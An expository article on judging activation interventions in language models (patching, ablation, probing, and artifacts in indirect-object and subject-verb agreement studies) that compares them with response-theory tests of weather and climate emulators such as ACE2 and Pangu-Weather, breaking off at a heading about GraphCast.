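# Judging activation interventions on language models without a reference response

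## What an activation intervention is meant to show

An activation intervention is an experiment in which a researcher runs a neural network on an input, overwrites some of the numbers it computes along the way, and records how the output changes. Researchers use these experiments to find out which internal quantities a language model computes with. For instance, a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" might store the fact that the subject is plural and use it to select the verb. If so, overwriting that stored information should change the verb. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

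An activation intervention is easy to run but harder to judge. The output may change because the researcher altered the right quantity, because something else changed along with it, or because the network broke. In weather and climate science, researchers can use theory to predict how a system should respond to a disturbance, then compare the experimental result with that prediction. Nobody has an independent theory of this kind for the internals of a language model, so researchers rely on scores computed from the model's own outputs or from a hypothesis about how the model works.

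### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to come next.

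The models in question are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Write $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, one for each token position. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step, a layer performs two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

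Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The running sum that all these components add to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get the logits.

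An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and token position while processing an input. Because the computation runs in a fixed order, a researcher can pause it at any layer, position or component, replace the activation there, and let the rest run as usual. The place where the researcher replaces the activation is called the site of the intervention.

### One patch, step by step

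A much-used test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tests GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to all other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also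 uses IOI, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably lower than 99.3% because the correct name there has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary and not just "John".

One way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small does something similar and stores which name occurs twice. Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, tests this idea as follows.

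1. Choose the prompt to intervene on, here the one above, and a second prompt that differs in the respect of interest: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
3. Choose a site, for example the residual stream at the last token, "to", after some middle layer.
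4. Run the model on the first prompt. This is the base run. On reaching the site, replace the activation there by the one saved from the source run.
5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

Without the patch, the logit difference should be near +3.56 in the base run. The source prompt is an ordinary IOI prompt with the roles exchanged, so the same difference should be near −3.56 there. Switching the whole input from base to source therefore changes the logit difference by about 7, which is the total effect. A patch that changes the logit difference by a large amount has carried over something that affects the choice between the names.

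Some patching outcomes follow from the architecture alone. In GPT-2, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The two prompts are identical up to the comma, so every activation up to that point is the same in both runs and patching there has no effect. At the position of the second clause's subject, copying the initial vector is equivalent to changing the prompt, so it produces exactly the total effect. At the final token, "to", copying the initial vector has no effect because the token is the same in both prompts, but copying the vector after the last layer reproduces the source run's logits in full. Between these layers and positions, the information has to travel from the name to the final position, and patching site by site shows roughly where this happens. It does not show what form the information takes, because this kind of patch copies an entire state.

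What a patch can find depends on the source prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the options for IOI. Swapping which name is repeated, as above, changes both the answer and its position in the sentence. Swapping the order of the names in the first clause while keeping the same giver changes only the position. Putting a third name in the second clause, so that no name is repeated, affects whatever depends on the repetition. Patching does not reveal components that the change doesn't affect. For example, if the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can locate the parts that process the person, but it will miss any part that encodes that the answer must be a country, because this is true in both runs.

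The direction of copying also matters. A researcher can copy activations from a run with the right answer into a run without it to see what restores the answer, or copy the other way to see what destroys it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these are different tests. In one, the output is right only when components A and B both carry the right information, so restoring A alone does not fix the output, but corrupting A alone ruins it. In the other, either component is enough by itself, so restoring A fixes the output, but corrupting A does no visible harm. Finding no effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

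### Ablation

A researcher who only wants to remove information doesn't need a matched source prompt. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt, which is called resampling. The choice matters because zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may depend on the average value of an activation as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages instead.

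Averaging over prompts removes what varies among them and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names rather than over IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and the average would have preserved this repetition, which the task depends on. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed. So what an ablation removes always depends on a set of prompts, as it does for a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between matched prompts, partly because it changes one thing and controls for others, and partly because it tends to leave the model closer to states that occur in normal operation.

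### Why reading information out is not enough

Probing is an older way to look for a variable inside a network, and it takes less compute than intervention. A researcher collects activations, labels each with a property of the input, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

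Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples with singular subjects, so subject number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered subject number from the resulting representations with 76 to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well on encoders trained on both singular and plural subjects. Pretrained word vectors explained part of this result, since accuracy fell to 67 to 71% when training started from random vectors. That was still well above chance and again about equal in the two conditions. In an artificial task, a probe could also detect a meaningless letter that had been inserted at random into the training strings.

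A model can use only information that is extractable from its activations, but *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) shows that extractable information can go unused. The study tested subject–verb agreement in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in a masked word in a sentence. A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. Lasri and colleagues then erased the number from the noun's activation by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing the direction it relied on, until no linear probe could recover the number. This harmed BERT's choice of verb form up to layer 8 but not after, so the verb no longer depended on the number still encoded at the noun in the upper layers. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if it does not.

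Barez and colleagues point out that if a model holds the same information in two places, erasing one copy may change nothing even though the model normally uses it. In BERT, the other results support a simpler reading, that the number information had moved to the position of the masked verb and the model no longer used what remained at the noun. Erasing number at the verb's position began to hurt performance only after layer 9.

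### Learned causal variables and three artifacts

The search is for a learned causal variable, a quantity that the network computes on natural inputs and uses in its later computation. Natural inputs are ordinary prompts, run without intervention. The first half of the definition requires that some feature of the activation, such as its coordinate along some direction, differs between singular and plural subjects before any intervention. The second half requires that later layers determine the verb partly from that feature, through the same pathway as on ordinary prompts.

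Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, present a good candidate. They used probes to find a few directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ in BERT's activations that separate singular from plural subjects. With $\lambda_j$ as the coordinate of the activation $h$ along $b_j$, their intervention is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j.$$

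Setting $\alpha = 1$ brings these coordinates to zero and erases information about grammatical number, while $\alpha = 2$ reflects them to the opposite side. A model without number information should get about half the verbs right by chance, but a model with the opposite number should get nearly all of them wrong. Intervening at all positions of layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, which is too far below chance to be explained by loss of information alone.

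Three kinds of artifact can pass for a learned causal variable, and subject–verb agreement supplies an example of each.

Artifact (a) is information that is present but unused. Noun number in BERT's upper layers is one case. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes another in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The study used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb when altered. Patching an unused quantity on its own has no effect, so a careful intervention exposes this artifact. With a coarse intervention, a researcher may find a direction for grammatical number with a probe, patch the whole activation around it, see the verb change, and credit the direction when something else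 in the activation caused the change.

Artifact (b) is a variable that co-varies with the real one in the chosen prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" to study agreement in larger Pythia models. If every pair in a set of prompts is like this one, the plural noun always ends in "s", and a patch from the plural run carries over both number and spelling. The verb then changes from "is" to "are" whichever of the two the model uses. In this kind of artifact, the patch does move a quantity that the model computes and uses, but the researcher gives that quantity the wrong name.

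Telling whether a site carries number or spelling requires different prompts, such as "The children", which is plural but has no final "s", and "The boss", which is singular but ends in "s". If the site carries number, a patch from "children" should produce a plural verb, just as a patch from "keys" does. If it carries spelling, the patch from "boss" should produce a plural verb and the patch from "children" should not. Some suitable test sentences already exist. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) lists results on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which tests irregular plurals separately with examples such as "The children isn't attacking Becky". The features that Solinsky and Pakhomov removed to obtain singular verbs also act on prompts like "the men in the park", which counts against spelling as the explanation in that model.

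Using pronouns as subjects is another way to remove the plural "s". *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) does this with prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb ending, but there are so few pronouns that number becomes hard to separate from the identity of particular words. An intervention meant to change the number of the subject might also be changing the number of the latest noun, since the two are always the same in a sentence with a single noun. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes a control among its 32,000 agreement prompts. Changing the subject changes the correct verb, but changing a distracting noun elsewhere in the sentence does not. Each such contrast rules out one alternative explanation, but others that nobody has thought of may remain.

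Artifact (c) is an effect made by the intervention itself, most plainly damage to the model. Hao and Linzen checked for damage by moving words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, which left BERT's predictions of those words intact. Moving them along eight random directions instead multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 52.8 on average. The check matters because their main results use $\alpha = 5$, which multiplies each coordinate by −4, possibly moving it well outside the range that ordinary sentences produce. Smaller values of $\alpha$ gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

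An intervention that only damages the model can look like a success. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a base run with the "wrong" answer usually gives that answer a high probability, so a patch that simply disrupts the model and evens out its predictions will shift the logit difference in the hoped-for direction. Damage can also look like success in tests of subject-verb agreement. The models of Yao and colleagues always preferred the singular verb early in training, before they had learned agreement. If a trained model falls back on the same default when it lacks information, erasing the information that "keys" is plural would yield "is", just as a successful transfer of "singular" would. Solinsky and Pakhomov find that Pythia-70m marks the plural much more effectively than the singular, as though singular were largely the absence of a mark. In such a model, turning a singular subject plural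 is a better test because it requires adding a specific signal.

An intervention can also activate parts of the network that are otherwise idle, so the mechanism a researcher observes may be one that the intervention triggered. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the correct name to the output only after an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do so. Barez and colleagues give a related warning that an intervention may produce the desired behaviour through an unintended pathway.

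### What a result can be compared with

Knowing the right result beforehand would help distinguish a learned causal variable from these artifacts. A reference response is a prediction of how the output should change under an intervention, obtained independently of the model under test. For some physical systems, linear response theory can supply one by predicting how averages shift under a small disturbance. Language-model studies usually use one of two weaker standards.

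One standard is the model's own output on the source prompt. Yao and colleagues call a component sufficient if patching it has roughly the same effect on the verb as swapping the subject noun in the prompt. This can be measured for any model and any pair of prompts. But the output comes from the model under test, so it can be wrong. At the end of training, their largest model chose both verbs correctly in 94.8% of prompt pairs, so in the rest at least one of the two outputs used as a standard was wrong. The output also shows only the result of changing everything at once, not what should happen when only one of several variables changes. And a patch can meet the standard perfectly without being informative, as copying the whole state at the last position after the last layer always does.

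The other standard is the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple procedure with named variables, changes one variable, and works out the answer. *Mission* (2024) applies this to GPT-2 models on an agreement task, scoring how often the patched model's output matches the source subject in grammatical number. In simple cases the two standards agree, because a competent model gives the same answer as the algorithm. They differ once the algorithm has more than one variable. For example, suppose the base is the original IOI prompt, with John as the giver, and the source is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The model's own answer to the source prompt is "Bob". If the hypothesised variable is the position of the repeated name, its value is second in the base and first in the source. When only that variable is changed to its source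 value, the algorithm discards the first name in the base prompt and outputs "John". The model doesn't produce this answer when run on either prompt, so the algorithm's prediction adds information that the model's own answers don't provide.

A prediction based on grammar or on the logic of the IOI puzzle is still weaker than a reference response. Both are independent of any language model, but they are only about words. Grammar determines which verb goes with "keys", but it can predict the effect of reflecting eight coordinates at layer 8 of BERT only if we assume that those coordinates represent the subject's number, which is the claim in question. The prediction also usually specifies only that "are" should now beat "is", and not by how much, so an effect half as large as it should be, or three times as large, would pass.

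A reference response would require a theory that predicts, before anyone runs the model, how far the odds of "are" should fall when a researcher halves the plural signal at a given layer. No such theory exists for language models, and current evaluation standards reflect this. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for the whole field that checks whether a method's importance scores agree with the "ground-truth" effects of interventions, and those effects are measured by intervening on the same model.

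## Linear response theory as a test of weather and climate emulators

An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a physical system such as the atmosphere. Weather emulators such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather take in the state of the global atmosphere as a grid of numbers and predict the state a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a longer forecast, called a rollout, which can cover days for weather emulators and decades for climate emulators. Developers mostly judge emulators by forecast accuracy and by whether long rollouts have the right averages and variability. An emulator can do well on both and still respond wrongly when a researcher changes something, for example by warming a patch of ocean.

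Researchers can often determine how a physical system should respond to a perturbation without using the emulator, either from the system's natural fluctuations or by running the same experiment in a physics-based simulation. Emulators therefore show how much researchers can learn about a neural network by comparing it with a reference response.

### The response to a small push

Write the state of a system as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, for example the temperatures at $n$ places. To measure how $x_k$ responds to $x_j$, start a large number of copies of the system in states that it visits naturally, add a small amount $\delta$ to $x_j$ in every copy at time 0, and let them run. Then run the same copies without the push. The impulse response is the difference between the two averages per unit of push:

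$$R_{kj}(t) = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\langle x_k(t)\rangle_{\text{pushed}} - \langle x_k(t)\rangle}{\delta}.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the copies. The functions for all pairs of variables form the impulse response operator $R(t)$. This definition follows Falasca (2026), *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, where each push is one hundredth of the variable's standard deviation and the averages are over at least 100,000 copies. Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system soon drift apart, so a single pair of runs would give little information about its response.

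A forcing that lasts for some time is a series of small pushes, so its effect is the sum of theirs:

$$\delta\langle x_k(t)\rangle = \sum_j \int_0^t R_{kj}(\tau)\, f_j(t-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $f_j(t)$ is the forcing applied to $x_j$ at time $t$. If a forcing switches on and stays constant, it eventually shifts the average of $x_k$ by its strength times the whole area under $R_{kj}$. This area is called the static susceptibility.

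Nobody can push the real atmosphere and rerun it, but the fluctuation-dissipation relation expresses the same response through the system's unforced behaviour:

$$R_{kj}(t) = -\left\langle x_k(t)\, \left.\frac{\partial \ln \rho(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|_{x(0)} \right\rangle.$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the probability density of the unforced states, which is high for states the system visits often. The derivative measures how fast the logarithm of this density changes with $x_j$ at the state the system occupied at time 0, and the average now runs over an unforced record. The formula works because pushing every copy by $\delta$ shifts the density along $x_j$, and to first order the shifted density is $\rho\,(1 - \delta\, \partial \ln\rho / \partial x_j)$. The pushed copies are therefore statistically the same as unforced copies with slightly different weights, and the unforced record already contains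 how unforced copies evolve.

The derivation requires the forcing to be small, because it keeps only the first-order term in $\delta$. The unforced system must be stationary, meaning its statistics do not drift over time, and $\rho$ must be smooth enough to differentiate. $x$ must also include every variable that affects what happens next. Otherwise, a system pushed to $x$ can evolve differently from one that reached $x$ naturally.

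The density of a complicated system is usually unknown. A common approximation is to treat it as Gaussian, which turns the relation into a product of matrices:

$$R(t) = C(t)\, C(0)^{-1}.$$

The entry $C_{ki}(t)$ is the covariance between $x_k$ at time $t$ and $x_i$ at time 0. According to Falasca, this version predicts changes in averages well even for many nonlinear systems. Predicting changes in the variance requires a better estimate of $\rho$.

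### A hidden driver

A small example shows why the list of variables has to be complete. Let $z$ drive both $x$ and $y$, which have no effect on each other:

$$\begin{aligned} dx &= (-x+z)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_1,\\ dy &= (-y+z)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_2,\\ dz &= -z\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW_3. \end{aligned}$$

The $dW$ terms are independent random kicks, and the factor $\sqrt{2}$ gives them a variance of 2 per unit time. In the long run, $z$ has variance 1, $x$ and $y$ each have variance 3/2, and the covariance of $x$ and $y$ is 1/2, so their correlation is 1/3. But the true response of $y$ to a push on $x$ is 0 at all times, because $x$ does not appear in the equation for $y$ or for $z$.

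This system is linear and Gaussian, so the matrix formula is exact. With all three variables in the record it gives

$$C(t)\,C(0)^{-1} = e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & t\\ 0 & 1 & t\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order $x$, $y$, $z$. The entry in row $y$ and column $x$ is 0, as it should be. The entry in row $y$ and column $z$ is $t e^{-t}$, so a push on $z$ reaches $y$ gradually and has its largest effect at $t = 1$.

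Now suppose that the record contains only $x$ and $y$. The covariances are the same as before, but the matrices lose the row and column for $z$:

$$C(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 3/2 & 1/2\\ 1/2 & 3/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C(t)\,C(0)^{-1} = e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1+t/4 & t/4\\ t/4 & 1+t/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula now puts the response of $y$ to $x$ at $0.25\,t\,e^{-t}$, or about 0.09 at $t=1$. The area under this curve is 0.25, so a researcher would wrongly expect a constant unit forcing on $x$ to raise $y$ by 0.25. The error arises because states with a high $x$ also tend to have a high $z$, which then raises $y$. Giving more weight to states with a high $x$ therefore raises the average $z$ too, but a real push on $x$ does not change $z$.

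An emulator trained only on $x$ and $y$ makes the same mistake. The best forecast of $y$ one time unit ahead from these two variables is $0.09x + 0.46y$, because $x$ carries information about the missing $z$. With enough data, an emulator that minimises squared error will learn these coefficients. Pushing $x$ by one unit in this emulator then moves $y$ by 0.09, and the fluctuation-dissipation relation predicts exactly the same wrong response from the same two variables. A useful reference has to come from a source that includes $z$, such as a direct experiment on the full system.

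### Emulators that see part of a system

Falasca ran this kind of comparison on the triad model, a nonlinear system with three variables and a structure borrowed from the equations of large-scale atmospheric flow. Because the equations are known, Falasca could obtain the reference response by perturbing the true model. The training data covered ten million time steps, enough that a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

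In the first experiment, both emulators were given all three variables. One was linear, and the other added a small neural network to the linear terms. Both reproduced how quickly each variable loses its correlation with its own past, but only the neural emulator matched the skewed distribution of $x_1$. It also reproduced how a push on $x_1$ changes the averages, and approximately reproduced the changes in variance. The linear emulator roughly reproduced the changes in the averages but could not show any change in variance, because in a linear model with constant noise a push shifts every copy by the same amount. Falasca then applied a slowly growing force to $x_1$. The linear emulator's largest error in the averages was in $x_2$, where its impulse response had also been worst.

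In the second experiment, $x_2$ and $x_3$ varied much faster than $x_1$, and the emulators saw only $x_1$. They had the form

$$dx = (Lx + n(x))\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $L$ is a number, $n(x)$ is a neural network and the noise $\sigma\,dW$ stands in for the two missing variables. With constant $\sigma$, the emulator failed to reproduce the distribution of $x_1$, its average recovered from a push too slowly, and its variance barely responded. Letting $\sigma$ depend on $x$ gave a much better distribution and a variance response of roughly the right shape. This makes sense given the true equations, in which $x_1$ multiplies $x_2$, so the fast fluctuations of $x_2$ disturb $x_1$ more when $x_1$ is large. Both responses still decayed too slowly.

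The two versions had almost the same response in the average, so any test of averages alone would have rated them as equally good. The better version still had the wrong response, even though its distribution was close to the true one. Falasca greatly reduced the remaining error by averaging $x_1$ over every ten time steps before training, which smooths out much of the influence of the missing variables. This works only if the missing variables are fast, and Falasca points out that the climate has no clear gap between fast and slow processes.

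### Right statistics with the wrong response

Even when all variables are observed, an emulator can have the correct long-run behaviour but the wrong response. Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, measured how often this happens. They added random noise to Lorenz-63, a three-variable toy model of convection whose state circles within one of two wings and switches between them at irregular intervals. Without noise, the states would settle onto a fractal set and have no smooth density, so the form of the fluctuation-dissipation relation given above would not apply.

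The test splits the response of $x$ to a push on $x$ into modes:

$$R_{xx}(t) = \sum_j \beta_j\, e^{\lambda_j t}.$$

Each mode has an eigenfunction, a function of the state whose expected value decays at the rate set by $\lambda_j$, sometimes while oscillating. The weight $\beta_j$ depends on which variable the researcher perturbs and which one they measure. In this system the two slowest modes decay at rates of 0.366 and 0.508 per unit time, so they take about 2.7 and 2 time units to fall to 37% of their initial size. The static susceptibility is the sum of $-\beta_j/\lambda_j$ over all modes.

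Böger and colleagues estimated all of these quantities from runs of 10,000 time units, for both the true system and each emulator. They never applied a force to either, so the reference is itself an estimate that relies on the fluctuation-dissipation relation. One check on its accuracy is that $R_{xx}(0)$ must equal 1, because a unit push on $x$ immediately moves $x$ by one unit. The estimates for the true system were within 0.83% of this value.

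Böger and colleagues then tested every rollout on its long-run statistics, the static susceptibility, and how closely the emulator's eigenfunctions match the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The long-run statistics are the distribution of $x$, its autocorrelation, the rate of switching between wings and the share of time spent in each wing. A finite run of the true system also deviates from the reference by chance, so they set the pass marks from independent runs of the true system and scored 50 fresh runs of it as if a perfect emulator had produced them. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed.

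| System | Long-run statistics | Static susceptibility | Slow modes | Slow modes, revised pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Sparse regression | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reservoir computer | 63 | 8 | 76 | 55 |
| Neural ODE | 93 | 9 | 24 | 7 |
| Neural SDE | 100 | 9 | 23 | 9 |
| Transformer | 79 | 13 | 19 | 9 |

The sparse regression is fitted using a set of simple terms that includes every term in the true equations, so it should pass. It failed on long-run statistics in 2 of 10 rollouts (20%), which is consistent with chance. This positive control shows that a correct model can pass the test.

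A reservoir computer is a large recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the output layer. Of 78 scored rollouts, 26 passed every check on long-run statistics and had the right static susceptibility, but 20 of those failed on the slow modes. Of the 48 runs of the true system that passed the same checks, 3 failed on the slow modes. The original pass marks for the modes came from only 16 true runs. When Böger and colleagues recalculated them from 50 runs, the failures fell to 14 of 26 for the rollouts and 1 of 48 for the true system. The failure rate depends on the pass marks, but it remained much higher for the rollouts than for the true system.

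The neural ODE, which uses a network to represent the rate of change of the state and learns from forecasts several steps long, had the reverse pattern. It switched between wings too often in every rollout and usually failed on long-run statistics, but it recovered the slow modes in about three quarters of rollouts. The neural SDE, which adds learned noise to the same network, behaved similarly. To check whether the numerical integration caused the excess switching, Böger and colleagues ran the true equations through the same integrator. These runs switched slightly too rarely, so the emulators must have learned the excess switching.

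The type of training may explain the difference. The slow modes change little within one step, so errors in them add almost nothing to the training loss when an emulator is trained only to predict the next step, as the reservoir computer was. These errors add more to the loss when training covers several steps. The transformer, which Böger and colleagues also trained partly on multi-step forecasts, showed the same pattern as the neural ODE, though they tried only one configuration and did not tune it.

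The static susceptibility did not reveal the problem because it sums over the whole response. In the true system, typically 89% of that sum builds up within the first time unit, before the slow modes have had time to decay. An emulator can therefore get the total right even if the slow part is wrong. The response to a different forcing might depend more on the slow modes and expose the error, but Böger and colleagues tested only a push on $x$.

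### Warming patches of ocean in ACE2

Tests of realistic climate emulators rely more on direct experiments than on the fluctuation-dissipation relation. One test concerns the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation at the top of the atmosphere, which depends on where the ocean warms as well as how much. Warming the tropical western Pacific increases low cloud elsewhere, which reflects sunlight and cools the planet, whereas warming the subtropical eastern Pacific reduces the low cloud there and lets more sunlight in.

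To map this dependence, researchers warm or cool one patch of ocean at a time in an atmospheric model and record the change in global radiation. The standard protocol uses 109 patches, each with a peak change of 2 °C. The resulting map is called a Green's function and is the equivalent of the impulse response for a lasting change at one place. If responses are linear, researchers can estimate how radiation changed over time by multiplying the map by the observed history of ocean temperatures and adding up the contributions.

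Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, did this with ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI. They used a version trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that estimates past states of the atmosphere by combining a weather model with observations. The resulting map resembled the average of five physics-based models, with the expected opposite signs in the western and eastern Pacific, although the local effects were weaker. But the history reconstructed from the map did not show the increase in energy lost to space that is expected as the planet warms.

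It is hard to say from this test alone what went wrong. Nobody has observed the true map, the physics-based models disagree on its details, and ERA5's trend in radiation is wrong. The reconstruction also depends on the size and sign of the patches, and ACE2's looked more realistic with patches 4 °C warmer. An older version of the emulator produced a reconstruction similar to those of the physics-based models even though its map was noisy and partly implausible, possibly because its errors cancelled. A plausible total therefore does not show that the parts are right, as was also the case with the static susceptibility in Lorenz-63.

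To have a known response to compare against, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, trained a new version of ACE2 on the output of a physics-based model, EAMv3. They could then run the same patch experiments in both and compare the results. This version did recover the downward trend in radiation from 1970 to 2020. Its map was less accurate. It had a correlation of 0.53 with EAMv3's map and differed from it by more than the estimated noise for many tropical patches, most of all in the eastern Pacific north of the equator. Its reconstruction also varied too little from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.32 watts per square metre compared with 0.50 in its own simulation of the period.

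The task is difficult partly because warming a patch raises radiation in some regions and lowers it in others. In the three cases that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the global effect was below 0.5 watts per square metre, a few percent of the largest regional changes, so small regional errors can outweigh it. They suspect that 51 years of training data contained too few different patterns of ocean temperature, and they do not yet recommend the emulator as a substitute for the physics-based model. Their result also comes from a different emulator than the one that failed, trained on different data. It shows that this type of network can learn a roughly correct response, but not that the version trained on ERA5 did.

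Falasca instead built a much smaller emulator for this one question. It tracks only monthly averages of 20 ocean temperature patterns and the global radiation. Falasca trained it on 600 simulated years with constant carbon dioxide. Given the ocean temperatures from a simulation with steadily rising carbon dioxide, it predicted a radiation trend of −0.034 watts per square metre per year. The physics-based model's trend was −0.043 after Falasca removed the direct effect of the gas. The emulator's predicted changes in variance were unreliable because they differed each time Falasca retrained the noise term.

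### Tests against known phenomena

In many tests of emulators, researchers have no numerical reference response and check only whether the emulator behaves as meteorologists would expect. Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran an influential early test of this kind in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They placed local disturbances in Pangu-Weather, starting from an average atmosphere that is smoother than any state in its training data. The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this.

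Hakim and Masanam ran four experiments. Steady heating of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near the heating, along with waves that travelled to higher latitudes. A disturbance in the North Pacific jet stream grew into storms with the familiar structure. When they lowered the pressure surface at one height without adjusting the wind, the air first flowed towards the low and within about six hours had turned to circle it, roughly as fast as the Earth's rotation requires. Weak tropical lows became hurricanes only if they were more than about 5 hectopascals deep at the start, and a hurricane that normally developed died out when the air contained no water vapour.

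These results make it unlikely that Pangu-Weather only matches patterns from its training data. However, Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, and they describe the results as "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" consistent with known behaviour. An emulator whose responses are half as strong as they should be could pass these tests. ACE2's map, for example, had the expected pattern but gave the wrong trend.

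Later work has added reference responses from numerical models. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studies how rainfall reacts to a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. The extra gas slows the atmosphere's heat loss. The heat released as water vapour condenses into rain roughly balances that loss, so rainfall has to decrease within days, long before the ocean warms. An earlier version of ACE had no input for carbon dioxide, so Mahesh and colleagues calculated the extra heating with a physics-based radiation code and added it at each step. They ran the same experiment in EAMv2, the physics-based model that supplied the emulator's training data.

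The standard version of ACE responded incorrectly. It calculates rainfall from information about the whole globe, and Mahesh and colleagues suspect that this makes it unreliable when the same small change occurs everywhere at once, which never happens in the training data. They built a version that calculates rainfall only from the air above each location and its immediate neighbours. Trained on the same data, this version matched the physics-based model in the direction and size of the global change. It also passed a simpler test in which the correct change in rainfall follows directly from basic physics. The response therefore depended on how the network was built as well as on the training data.

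Another line of work looks for relationships in observed data that emulators should preserve. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can satisfy every conservation law and balance that researchers test and still evolve wrongly, because many different dynamics satisfy the same limited set of constraints. They searched ERA5 for links between atmospheric waves and the later strength of the circulation around the Arctic, then checked whether the emulators Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu reproduced them. Each emulator departed from ERA5 in a different way, and ordinary forecast errors did not reveal these differences. But the links are statistical, and as the example of the hidden driver shows, an emulator can reproduce how one quantity predicts another and still respond wrongly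 when someone changes the first.

### Interventions on GraphCast's internal features

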